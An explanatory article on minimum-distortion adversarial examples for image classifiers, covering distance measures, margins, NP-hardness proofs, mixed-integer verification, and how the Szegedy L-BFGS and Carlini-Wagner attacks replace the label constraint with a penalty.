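# Why minimum-distortion adversarial examples were reformulated: from penalty methods to distance constraints

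## What is a minimum-distortion adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. The input is typically a photograph, and people still recognise what it shows, but the classifier puts it in an unrelated category. A photograph has many such altered versions, and the minimum-distortion adversarial example is the one that differs least from the original by some chosen measure of distance. Finding it is an optimization problem. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) formulated this problem for deep neural networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

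*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates early instances of adversarial examples to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when researchers showed that they exist for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering in 2013, independently of Szegedy and colleagues, that gradient-based optimization produces such inputs. Biggio's group looked for the input that the classifier would get wrong with the greatest confidence, while Szegedy's looked for the nearest input that it would get wrong.

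The nearest adversarial examples turned out to be very close to the original images. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small, undefended network's accuracy on its training images of handwritten digits to 0% with an average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of the images. Defences have appeared since, but in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still describe mitigation as a challenge that needs more research.

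### Classifiers, logits and access

For an image classifier, the input $x$ is a list of $m$ pixel intensities, each between 0 and 1. A neural network computes one real-valued score per class, and these scores are the logits, $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_k(x)$. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people usually read as probabilities:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}.$$

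Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves order. The cross-entropy loss for a class $y$ is $-\log F_y(x)$, which is about 0.41 for the first class in this example and 1.41 for the second. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower this loss for the correct labels. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and change the input to raise the loss.

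Doing that efficiently requires gradients. The gradient of a function at a point is the direction in which the function rises fastest, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps in the opposite direction. To compute gradients, an attacker needs white-box access, which is full knowledge of the network's architecture and parameters. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) defend this assumption as conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and apply the results to the original model.

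An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label $t$. The closest untargeted example is the closest of all the targeted ones, so in principle one could find it by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

### Measuring the change

Take an image of just two pixels, and add 0.24 to the first and 0.32 to the second. Four distances are in common use, and they give this change four different sizes:

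| Distance | What it measures | Size of the change (0.24, 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that differ | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.56 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 0.40 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one pixel | 0.32 |

The last three are norms, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the Lp size of a change $\delta$. L0 is a count and not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same.

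None of these distances matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and don't say which is best. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, calls attackers who must stay within a small Lp distance a "highly limited" model of real threats. It still argues for studying them, because the definition is precise and a classifier that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Resisting small Lp changes does not show that a classifier would resist realistic ones.

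### The original problem

Szegedy and colleagues fix an image $x$, a classifier $f$ that returns a label, and a target label $l$, and look for a change $r$:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The objective is the quantity to minimize, and the constraints are the conditions a solution must meet. The first constraint requires $f$ to output the wrong label. The second, usually called the box constraint, keeps every pixel inside its legal range, so the result is still an image. If $f$ already assigns $x$ to $l$, the solution is to leave $x$ unchanged. Otherwise the solution may not be unique, since two different images can be equally close to $x$.

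Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, pose essentially the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, but with any of the four distances in place of L2 and "any label except the true one" in place of $f(x+r) = l$. In the years between, researchers changed the form in which they gave the problem to an optimizer. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label constraint with a weighted penalty, and much of the later work fixed a maximum distance in advance and maximized the classifier's loss within it.

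The problem's form needs changing because the problem is generally not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When the objective and the set of allowed points are both convex, every local minimum (a point with no better point nearby) is also a global minimum (a point with no better point anywhere), so an optimizer that keeps moving downhill approaches the best solution. Distance is convex for L1, L2 and L-infinity, and so is the box. The set of images that a neural network gets wrong generally is not, so gradient descent can settle in a local minimum that is some way from the best.

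Projecting a point onto a set means moving it to the nearest point in that set. Projecting an image onto the box sets any pixel above 1 to 1 and any pixel below 0 to 0. The minimum-distortion problem is also a projection, of the original image onto the set of images that fool the classifier. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as projecting the test point onto the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

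A label is either right or wrong, which gives an optimizer no hint of how close it is to success. The margin does. For a true class $y$, or a target class $t$, it is

$$\text{untargeted: } Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'), \qquad \text{targeted: } \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x').$$

Either way, a positive margin is the lead in logits that the attack has to overcome. A margin of zero or below means the attack has succeeded; at zero two classes tie, which counts as a success by convention. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the untargeted margin is 1 and the targeted margin for the third class is 2.

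### A linear classifier, worked by hand

For one kind of classifier the problem has an exact answer on paper. Suppose the logits are linear functions of a two-pixel image, and that after a change of $a$ to the first pixel and $b$ to the second the margin is

$$2 - (3a + 4b).$$

For the attack to succeed, $3a + 4b$ must reach 2. The points where $3a + 4b = 2$ form a straight line, and the smallest change leads to the nearest point on that line.

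Under L2, the shortest route is perpendicular to the line, in the direction (3, 4). A step of length 1 in that direction lowers the margin by 5, the length of the vector (3, 4), so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the change is (0.24, 0.32). The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so moving both pixels equally is no farther than moving one. Moving each by one unit lowers the margin by 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so it is smallest when only the second pixel, which has more effect, moves. Moving it by one unit lowers the margin by 4, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

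In each case the distance is the margin divided by the most that a change of size 1 can reduce it, which is the dual norm of the coefficient vector (3, 4). The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. No smaller change can remove the margin because, by Hölder's inequality, $w \cdot \delta \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p$ for coefficients $w$ and any change $\delta$. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built an attack that applies this formula repeatedly to a linear approximation of the network.

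The L-infinity case helps show why invisible changes can be enough. Its dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the pixel coefficients. If an image has 100,000 pixel values, each with a coefficient of 0.01, the dual norm is 1,000, so changing every value by 0.002 can erase a margin of 2.

The box constraint can rule out this simple solution. Suppose the second pixel is already at 0.8, so it can rise by only 0.2. Clipping the L2 solution to (0.24, 0.2) leaves a margin of 0.48, so the attack fails. The first pixel has to change more to compensate, and the smallest allowed change that succeeds is (0.4, 0.2), at a distance of about 0.45. For a linear boundary, this is still a convex problem, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, solve it exactly in roughly the time it takes to sort the pixels.

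The margin also doesn't measure the distance to the boundary. Suppose the example had a third class that trailed the true class by only 1 logit, with a gap of $1 - (a + b)$. The untargeted margin at the original image would then be 1, set by the third class. But that class's boundary would be 0.71 away in L2, while the boundary of the class that trails by 2 is only 0.4 away, so the class with the larger gap is the easier target. Multiplying all the logits by ten would also multiply every margin by ten without moving any boundary.

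### Why the smallest distance matters

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an input as this smallest distance. An average or median over a test set summarizes the whole classifier but loses much of the information in the individual distances. In a made-up example, classifier A has smallest distances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 on four test images, and classifier B has 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. B has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.5. But if an attacker can move each image by up to 0.3, A gets all four right and B gets only two. If the attacker can move each image by up to 0.7, A gets none right and B still gets two.

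The robustness curve keeps all of this. It plots the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right against the budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change open to the attacker:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test inputs whose smallest distance exceeds } \varepsilon.$$

An input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero, so the curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls from there. Carlini and colleagues point out in their guidelines that one run of an attack that returns smallest distances is enough to plot the whole curve, by sorting the distances and sweeping a threshold across them. An attack designed for one fixed budget has to be run again for each point on the curve, or combined with a search over budgets for each image.

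Many evaluations have reported results for only one budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found this in 12 of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness that it counted at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. It also found that a ranking of models at one budget can fail to hold at a slightly larger or smaller one. This is still a problem in 2026. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied.

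### Attacks only bound it from above

All of this assumes that we know the smallest distance, which nobody does for a large network. If an attack finds an image that fools the classifier at distance $d$, the smallest distance is at most $d$, but the attack may have missed a closer image. A failed attack gives no bound at all. A robustness curve drawn from attack results therefore lies on or above the true curve, so any error overstates the classifier's robustness.

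The errors can be very large. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks with this defence, so the 0.5% had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks.

To establish a lower bound on the minimum distance, one must prove that no image within a given distance fools the network. Formal verification software can do this for small networks, and by alternating between proofs and counterexamples it can narrow the range containing the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this method to check how close the Carlini-Wagner attack came to the minimum. They took ten digit images and a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and ran the attack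 toward each of the nine wrong labels. Under the L-infinity distance, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042, the average true minimum was 0.038, and the average gap was about 12%.

That average is reassuring, but it comes from a tiny network and only the cases that were easy enough to finish. For many individual inputs, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the distance the attack had found. The cause was local minima. Gradient descent found the known solution when the researchers first moved the starting image slightly toward it, but small random moves helped little. The two-sided search remains a standard task in verification, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speeding it up, again on handwritten digits. For bigger models, researchers usually run several different attacks and keep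 the smallest distance found for each input. This tightens the bound but doesn't show how much closer the nearest adversarial example might be.

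## Why can the problem not be solved as it is written?

The original problem is to find the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r) = l$. General methods for constrained optimization need either a direction that moves a point closer to satisfying the constraint or a nearby point that already satisfies it. The label constraint provides neither. Rewriting the constraint provides a direction, but finding the true minimum is still computationally hard in the worst case.

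### The label has no useful gradient

A classifier assigns the same label across whole regions of image space, and the label changes abruptly at the boundaries between them. The constraint that the classifier gives $x'$ the wanted wrong label can be written as $c(x') = 0$, where $c$ is 0 when the classifier gives that label and 1 otherwise. Within each region $c$ is constant, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is undefined where $c$ jumps between 0 and 1, but these boundaries take up no volume, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

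The linear classifier in the worked example has margin $2 - (3a + 4b)$. A change of (0.23, 0.32) reduces the margin from 2 to 0.03, but $c$ is still 1 and its gradient is still zero, as at the original image. The margin's gradient is $(-3, -4)$ at both points, and a step in the opposite direction moves directly toward the boundary.

In the untargeted case, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write the constraint as an inequality between logits:

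$$\max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x') \ge Z_y(x').$$

This holds exactly when the margin is zero or negative. Apart from ties, the condition allows the same images as "any label except the true one", so the smallest distance doesn't change. Counting ties as successes guarantees that a solution exists. If ties didn't count, points on the boundary would not qualify, and an attacker could keep getting closer to it without ever reaching a nearest adversarial example.

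The margin has kinks, for instance where the runner-up class changes. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$, add many more. The kinks take up no volume, so a gradient exists almost everywhere, but an optimizer that assumes smooth functions can still perform poorly.

### The misclassified images have no projection formula

A common way to respect a constraint is to take a gradient step and then project back onto the allowed set. This is cheap when the set is a ball, meaning all points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x$. For L2, the projection shortens the change if it is too long:

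$$P(x') = x + \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|x'-x\|_2}\right)(x'-x).$$

For L-infinity, it clips each pixel separately:

$$P(x')_i = \min\big(\max(x'_i,\; x_i - \varepsilon),\; x_i + \varepsilon\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, projecting a change of (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.3, 0.4) under L2 and (0.5, 0.5) under L-infinity. The box constraint adds little work. Under L-infinity, a second clip to the range from 0 to 1 gives the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box. Under L2, Liang and colleagues note that projecting onto the box and then onto the ball gives an allowed image. The second step moves the image in a straight line towards $x$, which is inside the box, so the image stays in the box. The result may not be the nearest allowed image.

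Projecting onto the set of misclassified images is itself a minimum-distortion problem, so an optimizer that projected after every step would have to solve such a problem each time.

The set's shape is what rules out a simple formula. Consider a network that looks at a single pixel, where a change of $a$ gives the margin

$$0.6 - 3\max(0, a) - 2\max(0, -a).$$

The attack succeeds if the pixel brightens by at least 0.2 or darkens by at least 0.3. Changes of 0.2 and −0.3 both work, but their midpoint, −0.05, fails with a margin of 0.5, so the set of successful changes isn't convex. An optimizer that starts by darkening the pixel will stop at −0.3. Any small move from there either increases the distance or undoes the misclassification, so −0.3 is a local minimum, although 0.2 is a smaller change.

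We can solve this example by treating its two sides separately. Once we fix which ReLUs are active (passing their input through) and which are inactive (outputting zero), the margin is linear and the problem is convex. Real networks have far too many of these linear regions to treat each one separately. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the number of regions can grow as $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer. Even for a small image of a handwritten digit, $d = 784$.

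### Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can solve the problem efficiently on every network, even one that avoids checking all the pieces. A problem is in the class NP if someone can verify a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given a suitable short certificate. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

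In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

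The proof had gaps. It needed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the part of the network meant to do this accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired it and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their network has one input $x_i$ per variable and computes

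$$g(x) = \sum_i \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| - \sum_j \max\big(0,\; 1 - s_j(x)\big),$$

where two ReLUs compute each absolute value and $s_j$ adds up the three terms of clause $j$. For "A or B or not C", $s_j = x_A + x_B + (1 - x_C)$. If all $n$ inputs lie between 0 and 1, $g$ is at most $n/2$. It reaches $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

To turn this into an adversarial example problem, let $g$ be the logit of the wrong class and the constant $n/2$ the logit of the right one. On a grey image with every pixel at 0.5, $g$ is 0, so the classifier is correct. Some change of at most 0.5 per pixel raises $g$ to $n/2$ if and only if the clauses are satisfiable. An efficient method for finding the exact L-infinity minimum on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently.

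Katz and colleagues had proposed the satisfying input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that it can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Given that list, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The follow-up *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied the missing bound on the length of the original certificate. The title of *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) indicates that the hardness isn't confined to finely tuned weights.

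Even approximating the minimum distortion is hard. For a ReLU network with $n$ neurons and one output $F$, and an input where $F \le 0$, the minimum distortion is the smallest L1 distance from the input at which $F$ can become positive. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ of this distance on every such network, where the $o(1)$ term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

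The theorem covers only L1 distance. Its proof starts from the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. In the simplest version, the network has one yes-or-no input per set, all starting at 0. Switching an input to 1 selects its set and adds 1 to the L1 distance, and the output becomes positive only when the selected sets cover every element. The minimum distortion is therefore the size of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate.

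Weng and colleagues also gave a stronger corollary, which ruled out even certain algorithms slower than polynomial time. It assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some $\delta > 0$ no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with $n$ variables in $O(2^{\delta n})$ time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the hypothesis by giving an algorithm that beats every such bound, with a proof formalized in Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month. These results remove the support for both the corollary and the conclusion of Froese and colleagues that enumerating linear regions is essentially optimal. The NP-completeness result and the $\ln n$ theorem still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

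The refutation doesn't make exact attacks faster in practice. OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated from its parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

### Exact solutions by mixed-integer programming

The problem may still be solvable for particular networks, even though it is hard in the worst case. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates the whole minimum-distortion problem as a mixed-integer program, which has a linear or quadratic objective, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. The program uses a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain.

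Suppose a ReLU has input $z$ and output $h = \max(0, z)$, and we know that $z$ lies between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$. Let $s$ be 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The encoding is

$$h \ge z, \quad h \ge 0, \quad h \le z - L(1-s), \quad h \le U s, \quad s \in \{0,1\}.$$

With $L = -2$ and $U = 3$, the two upper limits are $h \le z + 2(1-s)$ and $h \le 3s$. If $z = 1$, setting $s = 0$ would require $h$ to be at most 0 and at least 1, which is impossible. So $s = 1$, and the linear constraints leave only $h = 1$, which is exactly the ReLU's output. If $z = -1$, setting $s = 1$ would require $h$ to be at most −1 and at least 0, which is also impossible. So $s = 0$ and the constraints leave only $h = 0$, again the ReLU's output.

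The solver first lets each $s$ take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem convex. At $z = 0$, the example ReLU can now output anything up to 1.2, although its true output is 0. Because the relaxed problem allows these extra outputs, it gives a lower bound on the true minimum distance. The solver then picks a ReLU, creates one subproblem with $s = 0$ and another with $s = 1$, and repeats. It can discard any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial example it has already found. This procedure, called branch and bound, may have to consider up to $2^k$ combinations of $s$ values when $k$ ReLUs are uncertain.

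Solving time depends heavily on the values of $L$ and $U$. If $L \ge 0$ or $U \le 0$, the ReLU can't change state and needs no yes-or-no variable. For the other ReLUs, replacing $L$ and $U$ with one symmetric bound raised the average time on a digit classifier from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds per image.

Tjeng and colleagues reported most of their times for an easier question, whether any adversarial example exists within a fixed L-infinity distance. These are their 2017 results for digit images at a distance of 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds on the main solve:

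| Network | Training | ReLUs | Uncertain ReLUs (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers | on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

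A network's total size is a poor guide to how long verification takes. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064, and the two small convolutional networks took different times although they differ only in their training. The number of uncertain ReLUs is a better guide, which fits Sälzer and Lange's finding that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The largest network, for small colour images, had 107,496 units and took 15 seconds per image on average, with 0.31% of images reaching the time limit. It was also trained to be easier to verify, and it misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images.

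Tjeng and colleagues found the minimum distance for small digit classifiers 100 to 1,000 times faster than Katz and colleagues' solver did. According to Weng and colleagues, that solver could take a few hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons.

Exact verifiers still take exponential time in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes branch and bound as unavoidable for any verifier that must eventually answer every query. A verifier that stops at a relaxation runs in polynomial time but leaves some queries undecided.

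### Local solutions with the constraint left in place

If a local minimum is good enough, a general solver can work with the margin inequality directly. Liang and colleagues did this in 2023 with PyGRANSO, a solver for constrained problems whose functions may have kinks. At each step, PyGRANSO uses gradients to build a quadratic model of the objective and a linear model of the constraints near the current image, and solves this simpler problem for a direction. If the direction makes too little progress towards satisfying the constraints, the solver reduces the weight on the objective and tries again. It then searches along the direction for a suitable step length. PyGRANSO therefore still uses a weight between distance and misclassification, but adjusts it automatically.

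Used naively, PyGRANSO was slow and often found poor solutions. One reason is that the box constraint contributes two inequalities for every pixel value, or 6,144 for a small colour image. Liang and colleagues fold these into a single condition, that the total violation is zero:

$$\big\|\max\big((-x',\; x'-1),\; 0\big)\big\|_2 \le 0.$$

The attack runs 50 steps from each of ten random starting points and continues only from the most promising one. For L-infinity, it adds a variable $t$, requires every pixel to change by at most $t$, and minimizes $t$, because otherwise each gradient of the distance would involve only the few pixels that change most.

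Because the method needs no projection, it also works for distances without a projection formula, including measures of perceptual similarity. It stops when the constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from being stationary both fall below set tolerances. At a stationary point, no small move gives a first-order improvement. Many attacks instead stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not they have converged. In three of four comparisons, the method was faster on average than Croce and Hein's boundary attack.

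By 2025 researchers had applied this approach to much larger networks. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) used IPOPT, a general solver for smooth problems, on digit classifiers with 128 to 8,192 neurons per hidden layer. They minimized the L1 distance subject to the network assigning at least 60% probability to a chosen wrong digit, which takes the image somewhat past the boundary. IPOPT needs second derivatives, so the networks used smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs.

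Researchers have compared two ways of presenting the network to the solver. The full-space version gives the solver a variable and a constraint for every neuron. The reduced-space version treats the network as one function and gives the solver only its values and derivatives.

| Parameters | Full-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU | Reduced-space, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s | 3 s | 2 s |
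| 1 million | 348 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| 5 million | 11,536 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 s | 12 s |
| 70 million | over 5 hours | 58 s | 8 s |
| 274 million | over 5 hours | 45 s | 3 s |

The full-space version spends nearly all its time in the solver, probably factorizing a matrix that grows with the network. In the reduced-space version that matrix stays the same size, but the solver has no access to the network's internal structure, which a global method would need to build relaxations. For a network with 5 million parameters, the full-space version returned a distance of 6.1 and the reduced-space version 5.9, so the full-space result was not the minimum, and the reduced-space result has not been shown to be the minimum either.

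### What "intractable" means here

The minimum-distortion problem is intractable in the sense that no known method can efficiently guarantee the global minimum for every network. Finding some nearby adversarial example is often quick, and computing a good lower bound can be too. On small networks, fast algorithms by Weng and colleagues gave lower bounds within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum. This is consistent with their theorem, which concerns the worst case.

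Local search can miss many adversarial examples or only a few, and this is true of other attacks as well as Carlini-Wagner. Tjeng and colleagues found that a strong gradient-based attack raised one digit classifier's error rate to 39% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, while the exact rate was 49%. For the same architecture trained and tested at a budget of 0.1, the attack gave an error rate of 4.1% and the exact rate was 4.4%.

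Moving the constraint into a penalty doesn't remove this hardness, because the penalized problem is also non-convex. It does remove the need for a solver that can handle a neural network as a constraint. Such solvers existed long before 2013, but Parker and colleagues found that even recent work with interior-point methods, the family that includes IPOPT, had used only networks with fewer than a million parameters. With a penalty, only the box constraint remains, and ordinary gradient methods can handle that for a network of any size.

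## How do the Szegedy and Carlini-Wagner attacks turn the constraint into a penalty?

Both attacks replace the label constraint with a second term in the objective, called a surrogate loss. This function has useful gradients and falls as the image gets closer to receiving the attacker's chosen wrong label. The penalized problem is to minimize a weighted sum of the distance and the surrogate loss within the box, where the penalty weight, $c$, sets the balance between the two terms. Nobody knows the right weight for an image in advance, so each attack solves the penalized problem several times with different weights and keeps the closest image that fools the classifier.

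### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues put the weight on the distance. For an image $x$ and a target label $l$, their penalized problem is

$$\text{minimize } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The surrogate is the network's training loss, computed as if $l$ were the correct label. For a softmax classifier, this is the cross-entropy, $-\log F_l(x+r)$.

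They minimized it with L-BFGS, which approximates Newton's method. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, while Newton's method also uses the curvature to choose a better direction and step length. But the curvature of a function of 784 pixels is a table of 784 × 784 second derivatives, and for a large photograph the table has billions of entries. L-BFGS avoids storing the table by estimating the effect of the curvature from the last few steps, often fewer than ten, and how the gradient changed over each one. A box-constrained version handles the remaining constraint by holding some pixels at their limits of 0 or 1 while it optimizes the rest.

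Around this sits a line search over $c$. The linear classifier from the worked example shows how the search behaves. Suppose it has only two classes, so that a change of length $s$ in the best direction gives a margin of $2 - 5s$. The penalized objective is then $cs + \log(1 + e^{2-5s})$, and its minimizer depends on $c$ as follows:

| Weight $c$ on the distance | Distance of the minimizer | Margin there | Attack |
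|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | −1.39 | succeeds |
| 2 | 0.48 | −0.41 | succeeds |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0 | succeeds (tie) |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.41 | fails |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | fails |

A heavier weight on the distance keeps the image closer to the original, so the largest $c$ that still succeeds, here 2.5, gives the smallest successful change. Szegedy and colleagues instead describe the search as finding "the minimum $c > 0$" for which the minimizer has the label $l$. Taken literally, this can't be right, because every positive weight up to 2.5 succeeds in the example, so there is no smallest one, and weights close to zero give very distant images. The phrase would fit if $c$ weighted the loss instead of the distance. Carlini and Wagner describe the same search as looking for whichever $c$ gives the nearest adversarial example.

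Szegedy and colleagues state that the procedure is exact when the loss is convex, as it is in this example, and only approximate for neural networks. They ran it in 2013 on several classifiers of handwritten digits. They reported distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, and since each image has 784 pixels, multiplying by 28 converts it to L2 distance:

| Digit classifier | Test error | Average distortion | As L2 distance |
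|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

Weight decay penalizes large coefficients during training. By the dual-norm formula, smaller coefficients should make a linear classifier harder to fool. Weight decay did increase the distances to the adversarial examples, but it also increased the error on ordinary images. The networks with hidden layers made far fewer errors on ordinary images than any of the linear classifiers, yet they were about as easy to fool as the most easily fooled linear classifier.

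The attack also worked on photographs. For AlexNet, a large convolutional network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, about a tenth of the figure for most of the digit classifiers. The network labeled all the published adversarial examples "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues reported that they found a close adversarial example for every network and every sample they studied.

### Seven candidates for the surrogate

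Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the surrogate loss. They take a function $f$ that should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target class $t$, and solve

$$\text{minimize } D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $D$ is the distance. Dividing Szegedy's objective by its own $c$ gives the same form with a weight of $1/c$ on the loss, so the move only reverses the direction of the search. The attack now looks for a small $c$ that succeeds.

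The choice of $f$ matters much more. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner compared seven surrogates on 1,000 digit images, with 20 search steps over $c$ per image and 10,000 gradient descent steps per value of $c$. In the table, $F_i$ is a probability, $Z_i$ is a logit, $(e)^+$ means $\max(e, 0)$, and softplus is the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$. The "easiest" and "hardest" columns use the wrong class that was easiest or hardest to reach for each image, and the middle column uses a random wrong class. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance over successful attacks and the share of all attacks that succeeded.

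| Surrogate | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 = -\text{loss}_{F,t} + 1$ | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2 = (\max_{i \ne t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3 = \text{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4 = (0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
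| $f_5 = -\log(2F_t - 2)$ | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| $f_6 = (\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7 = \text{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The low distances for $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ in the last column are misleading because they average only the easy minority of images on which those surrogates worked. Among the four surrogates that always succeeded, $f_6$ (the hinge, or targeted margin cut off at zero) gave the smallest distance in every column, and Carlini and Wagner built their attacks on it.

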